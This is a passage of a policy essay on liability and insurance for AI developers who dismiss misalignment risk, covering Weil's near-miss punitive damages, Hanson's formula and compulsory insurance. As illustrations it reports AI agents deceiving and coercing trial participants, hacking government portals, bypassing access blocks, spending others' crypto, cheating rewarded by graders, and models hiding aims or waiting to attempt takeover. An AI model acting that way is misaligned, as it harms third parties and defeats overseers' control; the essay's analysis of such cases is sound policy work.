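### Reaching owners, parents and lenders

Lawmakers could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm, though not the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Similarly, a $10 billion minimum would exclude an AI developer that had $500 million and could easily pay for the $50 million of expected harm that remains after the precaution. Compulsory insurance would avoid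 this because developers would pay a premium instead of holding the full sum.

Another option is to make a wealthier party pay for the harm. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. If the developer dismisses misalignment risk, the other party must also take the danger more seriously than the developer does, or it will have no more reason to act than the developer has.

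A parent company can satisfy Shavell's conditions, since it appoints the subsidiary's managers and controls its budget. But American courts rarely make a parent pay just because it owns the company that caused the harm. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's conduct only if there are grounds, such as fraud, to disregard the separation between them. The Court also held that a parent is liable for its own part in running the polluting facility. A statute could hold parents of AI developers liable without proof of such grounds or of the parent's own involvement. Companies would then gain less by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets.

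Individual shareholders are harder to collect from. In 1991, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, any tort damages the company can't. If a developer had $1 billion and owed $10 billion in damages, someone who owned 10% of it would owe $900 million. Large investors would have a strong reason to ask about safety before buying shares. But people who fund a developer that dismisses misalignment risk may do so because they share its optimism, and those who don't could sell to buyers with few assets or to foreigners outside the court's jurisdiction. The rule would also scare investors away from useful companies, and preventing that is much of the reason limited liability exists.

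Lenders have more reason for caution than shareholders, because they don't share in the profits if a risky release succeeds. But making them liable can discourage them from using that caution to influence borrowers. In 1990, a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could have to pay for a borrower's toxic waste if the lender was involved enough to influence how the waste was handled. This gave lenders a reason to stay out of borrowers' operations, and in 1996 Congress protected those that did not take part in management. Applying the 1990 court's approach to AI could discourage lenders from asking developers about the risks of a release.

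Giving victims priority over secured lenders in bankruptcy is simpler. In the example of the developer with $6 billion of chips and data centres, the victims would receive $6 billion instead of $1 billion. The lender would demand higher interest to cover the risk of losing its money.

Che and Spier found that their priority rule stops companies from borrowing too much, but weakens the incentive to take care for any given amount of borrowing. The extra interest lenders charge leaves the owners with less to gain from avoiding an accident. Making lenders liable for damages weakens the incentive even more. They prefer a compromise in which secured lenders rank ahead of victims up to a fixed limit, and any further borrowing ranks behind victims.

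Their objection is weaker if the lender can adjust the interest rate to the developer's precautions. Suppose a lender could lose $5 billion because victims are paid first, and it correctly puts the probability of harm at 1%. It expects to lose $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it. It could offer a discount of up to $25 million to a developer who takes the $20 million precaution, and even a developer who sees no danger would want the discount. The lender would have to verify the precaution, and the developer would need to have borrowed a lot. Many AI start-ups raise most of their money by selling shares, so they have no large lender.

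## Using punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

If an AI system killed a million people, the harm would come to $10 trillion at the regulators' figure of $10 million per life. On AXRP, Weil said that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of that sum. A worse disaster could bring down the courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages.

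Uninsurable risks are risks of harm so large that nobody could collect a damages award for it. Every developer is judgment-proof against harm of this size, so compensatory damages give developers too little reason to prevent it, even if they judge its probability correctly.

American law also sets damages for death too low. In almost every state, survivors can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for the value of that life to the person who died. Weil points out that a quick and painless extinction would therefore produce no damages, because it would leave no survivors. He doubts that any court would accept that result, but he would still change the statutes.

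### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. After a near miss, meaning a harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one could have happened, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

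His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes them ill and they sue. The system reveals its misalignment in a fairly harmless way, perhaps because its only goal was to finish the trial. But whoever deployed it couldn't have been sure beforehand that it would fail so mildly.

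Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the court finds the deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

### The formula

The general rule appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil asks researchers to help estimate its terms:

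S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

For example, a release might have a 1% chance of causing a $100 million incident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The table treats all the victims of the incident as one plaintiff.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm that nobody could collect for | $10 million |
| CP | The plaintiff's own loss | $100 million |
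| CT | Total collectable harm expected from the release | $1 million |
| EP | How far precautions against this injury also reduce the uninsurable risk | 1 |
| EA | The average of that figure over all the collectable harms | 1 |
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $1 billion |

The catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million per release, but only 1% of such releases produce an incident that reaches court. Damages in each of those cases therefore have to be $1 billion for developers to bear the full expected cost.

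EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. These elasticities are meant to concentrate punitive damages on the incidents most closely related to the catastrophe.

Suppose the release could cause two kinds of $100 million incident, each with a 0.5% chance. In one, agents break into other people's computers, and EP is 1. In the other, the system makes billing errors, and EP is 0.2. The average EP is 0.6, so victims of a break-in would receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and victims of billing errors about $333 million. The developer's expected punitive damages still total $10 million.

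Only the relative size of the elasticities matters. If every incident had an EP of 0.1, the ratio would be 1 and the developer would pay as much as if every EP were 1, even though preventing incidents would do little to prevent the catastrophe.

Weil also applies the formula inconsistently. He defines CT as the harm the developer should have expected, but then says estimating it means finding out "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done". The two differ greatly if the incident was unlikely. If CT were the actual $100 million, the punitive award would be $10 million instead of $1 billion. The developer would face that award only 1% of the time, so it would expect to pay $100,000 in punitive damages for a $10 million risk.

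The clinical trial example has this problem because it spreads $2 billion over the people who were actually hurt. If the chance of hurting them was 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion to charge for the whole risk. Only the definition based on expected harm serves Weil's purpose, but it produces much larger awards.

N is the hardest term to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that it is capable of each and the chance that it would act on that capability. If these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in a million. Adding up the expected harm from each catastrophe on the list gives a lower limit on the total, since evaluators will miss some possibilities.

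The court would set N at what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time of training or release. The developer's sincere belief that N was zero would not reduce the award, just as sincere belief is no defence to negligence.

### What a dismissive developer expects to pay

The proposal's main attraction for governing dismissive developers is that the court's estimate of the catastrophe replaces the developer's own. But the developer still relies on its own estimate of how likely the incident is, and it pays nothing unless the incident happens.

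Suppose the developer faces strict liability and can pay the full $1.1 billion. For $2 million, it could buy a precaution that halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe. The precaution is worth $5.5 million to society.

| Believed chance of the incident | Expected bill without punitive damages | Expected bill with them | Does the developer spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $1 million | $11 million | Only with punitive damages |
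| 0.4% | $400,000 | $4.4 million | Only with punitive damages |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $1.1 million | No |
| 0.001% | $1,000 | $11,000 | No |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | No |

The punitive damages multiply every developer's expected liability by eleven. A developer that considers an AI takeover impossible but accepts the 1% chance of an incident would therefore act as if it believed in the takeover risk too. It would buy the precaution if it put the chance of the incident at about 0.36% or higher, compared with 4% under compensatory damages alone.

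A developer might even pay for a precaution that reduces only the risk of catastrophe. Halving N would cut the punitive award from $1 billion to $500 million, an expected saving of $5 million for a developer that accepts the 1% estimate. The developer doesn't have to believe the precaution works, as long as it expects a jury to believe so.

That expectation may be the weak point. A developer that thinks the catastrophe is science fiction may also think its experts will persuade a jury of this. It would then expect N to come out near zero and its bill to fall back towards $1 million.

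The proposal therefore suits a developer like the one LeCun's remarks describe, which thinks that sandboxes can fail but that machines will never take over. It gives much less incentive for care to a developer that expects its systems to cause no trouble at all.

### OpenAI's incidents as test cases

The proposal depends on near misses being far more common than catastrophes. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, but it falls to $100 billion if there are only 10 near misses per catastrophe.

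Extinction would require far more near misses. If it is valued at $80 quadrillion, as in Weil's exchange with Filan, keeping each award to $10 billion would take 8 million near misses per extinction. In his paper, Weil assumes that developers could insure up to $1 trillion, and awards of that size would reduce the number to 80,000.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts will find enough harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks. OpenAI published a set of cases in 2026 that can be used to check this. In September, it released the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, it had described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

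*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the best-known case from government emails. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

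In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A third agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent money from it to complete a test.

As in Weil's clinical trial, each agent in these cases had an ordinary task and broke through a limit to finish it. Someone who fears a catastrophe can argue that a more capable system that behaved the same way would do far more damage. A sceptic can answer that the agents were trying to get data or complete a test, and that nothing they did looks like an attempt to take over anything. Both readings fit the facts, so a jury would have to choose between experts who disagreed about N by several orders of magnitude.

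The elasticities would be just as contentious. OpenAI responded to the incidents by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation, tightening security, extending its monitoring and improving how it grades agents' behaviour. Blocking internet access prevents this kind of break-in but may do little to change how a released model behaves. Better grading could matter more. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, who argues that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating and so made it more likely. If Bengio is right, the break-in has a high elasticity when the developer prevents it by fixing the grading, and a low one when the developer only blocks internet access. The formula assigns one elasticity to each injury and provides no obvious way to choose between the two.

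Near misses seem to be common. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But no catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes.

Small losses create a different problem, because they give each victim little reason to sue. Suppose 100 organisations each spent $100,000 investigating an intrusion, and OpenAI should have expected this total loss of $10 million. An uninsurable risk of $10 million would then add $100,000 in punitive damages to each claim. That amount is easy to pay and to defend as proportionate, but hardly anyone would hire experts on AI catastrophe to recover $200,000. Unless the victims could sue together, the developer would probably never pay. If incidents are rare and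 serious, victims have good reason to sue, but the awards may be too large to collect.

Victims also have to find out what happened. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, reports that the public learned from Reuters rather than from the company that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. A developer that saw no danger in its agents would have little reason to review billions of runs.

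### The recklessness threshold

American courts would not currently award the punitive damages Weil wants, because they require malice or recklessness, which he describes as a step beyond negligence. Filan described a reckless person as someone who says, "I know this could be risky, but I don't care."

In California, malice is one ground for punitive damages. Unless the defendant meant to cause injury, malice requires a conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, and the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A developer that sincerely never believed in the danger can argue that it had nothing to disregard. A developer whose management ignored a memo from its safety team about the danger is much more exposed. The requirement therefore protects developers that dismiss the risk, which are the ones that most need an outside estimate of it.

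The American Law Institute defines recklessness more broadly, so it can cover developers who don't believe in the risk. Under its definition, people are reckless if they know facts that would make the risk obvious to someone else in their position and fail to take a precaution that is a very small burden compared with the danger. OpenAI's published incidents are facts of this kind, and a developer that has read them would struggle to call break-ins by agents a surprise. The risk of catastrophe is much less obvious, and the precaution might be a year's delay, which isn't a small burden.

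Weil would remove the threshold. He thinks state courts have the power to do so but probably won't, because the change is so large. Trout objects that the change would affect all of tort law, not only AI. State legislatures could make it by statute, although Weil concedes that they almost never pass laws that make defendants easier to sue. He hopes that if lawmakers consider banning or pausing AI development, making companies pay for their risks will look moderate by comparison.

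### The constitutional limits

Even a statute would have to satisfy the US Supreme Court, which limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it. A jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court reduced to $2 million. The Supreme Court held that the reduced award, 500 times the compensation, was still grossly excessive. It told courts to consider the blameworthiness of the conduct, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the penalties for similar misconduct.

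In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company for harm of $1 million. The Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, though it left room for higher ratios where especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss.

Under Weil's formula, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages for an average injury is N divided by CT. In the $10 trillion catastrophe example, the ratio is 10 to 1, so a limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the punitive award only from $1 billion to $900 million. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1, and the same limit would cut each participant's punitive damages from $20 million to $900,000. The limit matters most when nearly all of the danger comes from the possible catastrophe, which is the kind of case Weil designed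 the scheme for.

Some precedents support punitive damages that are many times the compensatory damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. This reasoning is close to the idea of a near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. In an AI catastrophe, almost all victims would be outside the lawsuit.

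Weil argues that a statute would at least give companies fair notice of what they might owe, which is one of the Court's concerns, but notice would not obviously answer the objection about strangers. He also suggests diverting part of the award to an AI safety fund, so that a few plaintiffs don't collect money meant to reflect a danger to everyone. This seems fairer, but an award that the government shares could also be challenged under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

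### Where insurance is illegal

Some states ban insurance against punitive damages, and many policies exclude them anyway, as Cooter (1999) notes in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*. The states with such bans had about 142 million residents, more than half of the American population, according to Viscusi's figures for the years around 1990.

The usual reason for banning insurance against punitive damages is that a wrongdoer who can pass the punishment to an insurer hasn't really been punished. This makes sense if the damages are meant to express disapproval. But Weil wants them to make developers take account of a cost, and a premium that reflects the risk would do that.

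A ban on insuring punitive damages would seriously weaken Weil's scheme. A start-up with $200 million can't pay a $1.1 billion award, so without insurance it would ignore most of the extra liability. Weil also relies on insurers to correct developers who misjudge the risk, but an insurer that covered only the $100 million of compensation would have no financial reason to assess the risk of a catastrophe.

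### Two other ways to calculate the damages

In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that damages should exceed compensation when injurers sometimes escape liability. If an injurer has a probability q of being held liable for harm it causes, damages should equal the harm divided by q. Suppose a company has a 25% chance of being held liable each time it does $100,000 of harm. When it is held liable, the court should order it to pay $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. The company's average payment then equals the harm it does.

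Multiplying damages to account for harms that victims can't discover or prove would be useful for the OpenAI incidents. If victims could discover and prove only one break-in out of four, courts could multiply the damages by four, without estimating the chance of any catastrophe. The argument for doing this does not depend on malice or recklessness.

Polinsky and Shavell's formula multiplies damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. It can't be applied directly to extinction, because q is then zero and no multiple is large enough. Weil keeps the aim of making expected payments equal expected harm, but would collect the money in cases where less harm occurred. He admits that courts haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he calls "much more prestigious people than I am". He guesses that many judges see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behaviour,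 so awarding them without serious fault seems wrong to those judges.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule in a blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely fast.) Hanson is less worried than many about this happening soon, but wanted a policy that would work reasonably well whoever is right. Developers would be strictly liable for certain AI harms, would have to carry insurance, and would owe

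D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the victims' loss, while M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N here is a count of how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
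- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 2, and a breach like the one at Medicare costs $1 million to repair. A court might count four conditions because the system was an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, was negligently monitored, and took someone else's data. The developer would then owe $176 million. If the court decided that the monitoring was adequate and that copying statistics isn't theft, the developer would owe $44 million.

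The formula therefore leaves more room for argument than it first seems to. Weil makes the same criticism, and adds that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that giving them equal weight is arbitrary, and that the result only loosely tracks the risk the developer took. He would rather have juries try to estimate the right quantity, even if they get it wrong. But he accepts that a legislature could write a fixed formula into law if someone found a good enough one.

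Hanson's approach has two advantages against a dismissive developer. No one has to prove how likely a catastrophe was, so the developer can't hope to win by calling experts who say it is impossible. And because of M, an incident that barely harmed anyone can still be expensive for the developer. A response to the post, also called *Foom Liability*, describes initially seeing the proposal as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but supports it as a modest improvement on a pause. The lack of precision seems acceptable, since a developer that rejects the whole idea of catastrophe is more likely to take a checklist seriously than a jury's estimate of catastrophic risk. For the incentive to work, though, the developer still has to believe that an incident could happen.

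### Noisy juries

Trout expects courts' estimates of catastrophe risk to be ad hoc and highly variable, and to ignore much of the available information. Experience with ordinary punitive damages supports this. Cooter reports that juries had recently awarded punitive damages ranging from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensation. People tend to agree about which wrongs are worse, but not about how large the damages for each should be. Cooter concludes that juries need precise instructions for calculating them.

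Weil replies that random errors in juries' risk estimates do little harm if the estimates are right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. He adds that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and have less evidence than juries do.

The first reply fails if the developer has limited assets. Suppose half of juries would award nothing and the other half $2 billion. The average award is $1 billion, but a developer with only $1 billion to lose would pay $500 million on average. It can't pay the large awards in full, so they don't make up for the small ones.

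Getting awards right on average is also very hard when juries' estimates vary so widely. If 99 juries in 100 put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a million and the other put it at one in 1,000, that one jury's $1 trillion award would raise the average from $1 billion to about $11 billion.

The comparison with regulation is fairer, but it also has limits. A regulator deciding whether to require a $20 million test needs to know only whether the risk is large enough to justify it. A jury applying Weil's formula needs a specific estimate of the risk, and an estimate ten times too high makes the award ten times too large.

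Trout also predicts that punitive damages will send developers such an indirect signal that good lawyers may look like a safer investment than good safety research. This is most plausible for dismissive developers, because they already think the catastrophe is imaginary and would see their problem as persuading a jury. Trout would replace the scheme with compulsory state insurance.

### Viscusi's evidence

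Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, argued for abolishing punitive damages in corporate safety and environmental cases. He reasoned that if juries award them at random, a company can't reduce what it expects to pay in damages by spending more on safety, so the awards can't improve safety. They may instead lead companies to withdraw useful products.

Viscusi tested whether punitive damages deter harm by comparing the four states that did not allow them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. From 1988 to 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people. States that allowed punitive damages but banned insurance for them, where the deterrent should have been strongest, had 10.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of facilities that reduced their toxic discharges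 was 36% in both groups. He reports similar results after adjusting for differences such as income and industry.

This is a reason to doubt that punitive damages, as juries then awarded them, made chemical plants safer. Exxon gave the study a grant while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but the comparison is simple enough for others to check. But four states are a small sample, and federal regulation applied to plants everywhere, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

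This evidence is weaker against Weil's proposal, since he wants to replace rare and unpredictable awards with ones that rise and fall with the risk. Viscusi answers that reformers never get the refined rules they propose. States that had changed their rules had mostly imposed caps, and he thought the calculations that economists recommend were probably too difficult for juries. A scheme that depends on estimating N and two elasticities would require calculations of that kind.

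### Hiding small incidents, and catastrophes without warning

Weil worries that if small incidents become very expensive, a developer might work hard to prevent them and do nothing about the catastrophe. His formula partly guards against this. If the developer cuts the chance of the $100 million incident from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, CT falls to $100,000 and the punitive award rises to $10 billion, so the developer's expected punitive bill is still $10 million.

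Punitive damages stop working when the award exceeds what the developer can pay. At a 0.01% chance of an incident, the award should be $100 billion, which makes the expected charge $10 million. A developer that could pay at most $10 billion would expect to lose only $1 million, without having made the catastrophe any less likely.

Concealing incidents is cheaper than preventing them. Each of OpenAI's 19 reports would be useful evidence for a plaintiff under Weil's scheme, and a developer facing $1 billion per near miss would hesitate to publish anything similar. A legal duty to report incidents would help, as would multiplying the damages when a developer had hidden an incident. Neither measure would affect a developer that doesn't look for incidents, unless the law also required it to look.

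Some catastrophes may give no warning. Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. On this view, the systems that get caught would be those with short-sighted goals or poor judgment, while a more dangerous system would wait until it could succeed. Weil replied that even capable systems might attempt a takeover too early and fail, and that if one system produced no near misses, a very similar one probably would.

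In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that punitive damages would not reduce uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. If there turn out to be many such risks, he would consider requiring government approval before release.

Weil also argues that the scheme could work without any near misses happening, because developers who expect to pay for them would be careful enough to avoid them. This may be true of developers that already worry about misalignment. A dismissive developer does not expect to pay, and would probably become careful only after seeing another company pay a very large award.

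## Requiring insurance so that someone else estimates the risk

A developer that dismisses misalignment risk can ignore the threat of damages because it never expects to pay them. If the law required liability insurance before a company trained or released an AI system, the developer would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, before any harm occurred. Weil relied on this answer when Filan raised the problem of developers who don't believe in the risk. Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on nuclear power, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a market survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

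In the $10 billion example, suppose an insurer uses the true probabilities and charges just enough to cover its expected payments. Full cover then costs $100 million without the $20 million precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution therefore leaves the developer $30 million better off, even if the developer puts the chance of harm at zero.

The premium also affects the decision to release a system. In the earlier example of five developers with $300 million systems, the two that underestimated the harm released theirs. If each developer first had to pay a premium equal to the $400 million of expected harm, none of them would release its system.

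Insurance has to be compulsory to have this effect. A developer that puts the risk at 0.001% thinks $10 billion of cover is worth $100,000, so it won't voluntarily pay $100 million for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI risks insurers cover, lists a premium acceptable to both sides as one of its tests of insurability. No premium would be acceptable to both a dismissive developer and an insurer that takes the danger seriously.

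Requiring insurance is politically harder than imposing strict liability alone. A senator who dismisses misalignment has little reason to oppose strict liability for harm he doesn't expect, but developers would have to pay premiums from the start. The senator could still support the requirement if he expected insurers to share his view and charge very little, but a developer facing a $100 million premium for what it considers an imaginary risk would lobby hard against it.

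### Three ways the premium can fail

The precaution pays for itself only if the insurer can observe it, covers enough of the harm and believes in the risk.

| Situation | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Does the developer spend $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of cover, accurate insurer | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Insurer can't observe the precaution | $100 million | $100 million | No |
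| $4 billion of cover | $40 million | $20 million | Only just |
| $1 billion of cover | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| Insurer puts the risk at 0.001% | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |

An insurer that can't observe whether a developer takes the precaution charges the same premium either way. Full cover then makes some developers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A rich developer with correct beliefs about the risk would have paid for the precaution to protect its own money, but once fully insured it has none at stake.

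Insurers usually limit moral hazard with a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. This works only on policyholders who think a loss could happen. A dismissive developer would see a large deductible as a way to lower its premium at no expected cost. If it could choose a $9 billion deductible, the insurer would cover only the last $1 billion of harm, and the precaution would save just $5 million in premiums. A statute that relied on insurance would have to limit deductibles.

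Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take a particular precaution. This works even if the developer dismisses the risk, because it can't release the system without a policy. But if the insurer could refuse to pay whenever the developer broke this condition, victims might not be compensated. The statute could require the insurer to pay victims anyway and let it recover the money from the developer.

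If the required insurance covers only part of what a developer could lose, the developer's decision still depends partly on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer with $10 billion puts the risk at 0.3% and must buy $2 billion of cover. The $20 million precaution would save it $10 million in premiums and, by its own estimate, $12 million in expected losses on the $8 billion it would have to pay itself. The combined saving of $22 million justifies the precaution, whereas without insurance the developer would expect to save only $15 million. Partial cover can therefore persuade a mildly sceptical developer to take the precaution, but a firmly dismissive one would see little benefit beyond the $10 million saved in premiums, which is less than the precaution costs.

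Requiring insurance does not change the developer's incentive if the insurer also dismisses the risk. With full cover, the developer has reason to take the precaution only if the insurer puts the risk at 0.4% or more, the same threshold that applied to the developer's own estimate under strict liability. Competition between insurers makes this threshold harder to meet. If five insurers estimate the risk at 2%, 1.4%, 1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, their average is correct, but the developer will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, which would cut its premium by only $10 million for the precaution. An insurer that undercharges for a rare disaster may also profit for many years before a claim exposes the mistake.

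Even an insurer that estimates risk accurately bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, rather than the harm it expects to happen. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the premium would fall to $10 million and the saving from the precaution to $5 million. For this reason, comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) dispute the suggestion by California's advisers that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs, and argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. For the same reason, an insurer that can't legally cover punitive damages won't charge for the risks those damages are meant to reflect.

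### When an asset requirement does better

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared compulsory insurance with a rule that excludes anyone whose assets fall below a minimum. Under the insurance rule he studied, which is the usual one in American statutes, a party's cover plus its remaining assets must reach a required amount, z.

If insurers can observe care, a party that has to buy cover chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

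x + p(x)z,

just as if it owned z. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who can reduce the chance of a much larger harm by 0.1 percentage points. Without insurance, this is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover, it takes $500 off the premium. The best insurance requirement then does better than the best asset requirement, which keeps poor parties out but does nothing to make the others more careful.

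If insurers can't observe how careful people are, insurance makes people less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves them with less money to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, restated here in millions of dollars, a company has a 15% chance of causing $100 million of harm, or 10% if it spends $2.49 million on a precaution. Half the companies have $20 million and half have $50 million.

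With an asset requirement of $50 million, only the richer companies can take part. The precaution saves each of them 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, which is just enough to justify it. If a higher requirement made them buy insurance, the premium would leave them with less than $50 million to lose, and they would skip the precaution. A lower requirement would let in the poorer companies, which would also skip the precaution.

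In another example, care doesn't affect the risk, and the only question is which companies should take part. Requiring insurance does better in this case because companies with few assets can still take part if they earn enough to justify the danger.

Shavell adds that if a company's victims are its own customers, these requirements tend to do harm, because customers already take the risk into account when they decide what to buy. If the victims are strangers, he considers full compulsory cover desirable as long as insurers can observe how much care the company takes, since a company can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium.

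All of this assumes that companies know the true p(x), but a dismissive developer underestimates it. An asset requirement leaves the developer to estimate the risk, so a developer that puts it at 0.001% skips the precaution even with $10 billion in the bank. Insurance that can't reward care does little damage here, because such a developer wouldn't have taken care anyway. The premium still discourages it from releasing systems whose expected harm exceeds their value. Insurance is therefore the better rule for dismissive developers in more cases than Shavell's model suggests.

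Statutes that require insurance usually let a party meet the requirement with its own assets instead. A developer with $10 billion therefore wouldn't have to buy insurance, and nobody else would estimate its risk. A rule meant for developers who dismiss the risk has to require insurance even from companies that could pay damages without it.

### Who would decide how much cover to require

Under Weil's proposal, the required insurance coverage would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, so someone would have to decide how many dollars of coverage each level of capability requires. A legislature could set these amounts and leave an agency to assign each system a level by testing whether it can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or copy itself to other computers.

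The agency would estimate how much harm a system could do, and the insurer would estimate how likely that harm is. This division would be useful because experts who disagree about whether an AI system would ever attack a hospital might still agree that it has the skills to do so.

A developer that ran the tests itself would save money if its model scored poorly. If a low score on hacking cut the required cover from $10 billion to $4 billion, the premium would fall by $60 million. The agency would therefore need to run the tests or appoint someone to do so. It would also have to impose the insurance requirement before training. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal training and testing, and a requirement that applied only at release would not have covered those break-ins.

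The likelihood of harm is the harder part of the risk to estimate, and the evidence for it may get worse. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its models are getting better at evading some safety methods, for example by hiding their aims, and that this may leave it less able to measure how well aligned they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer would know less than the developer and would rely on much the same tests.

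### What insurers will cover today

Insurers are moving away from AI risks. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and by September more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover just because the victim's complaint mentioned AI. Some insurers, including AIG, have obtained the right to use an exclusion but say they have no plans to do so.

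The exclusions still leave some AI risks covered. A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, shows whether eight common types of business policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in nine. Injury and property damage caused by a defective AI system are still mostly covered. A mandate to insure against third-party harm could build on that cover, but it would leave out strangers whose bank accounts an AI agent had emptied.

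Older policies that don't mention AI may also cover it by accident. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies. These policies might compensate victims, but they give developers no incentive to reduce the risk, because insurers haven't charged for it.

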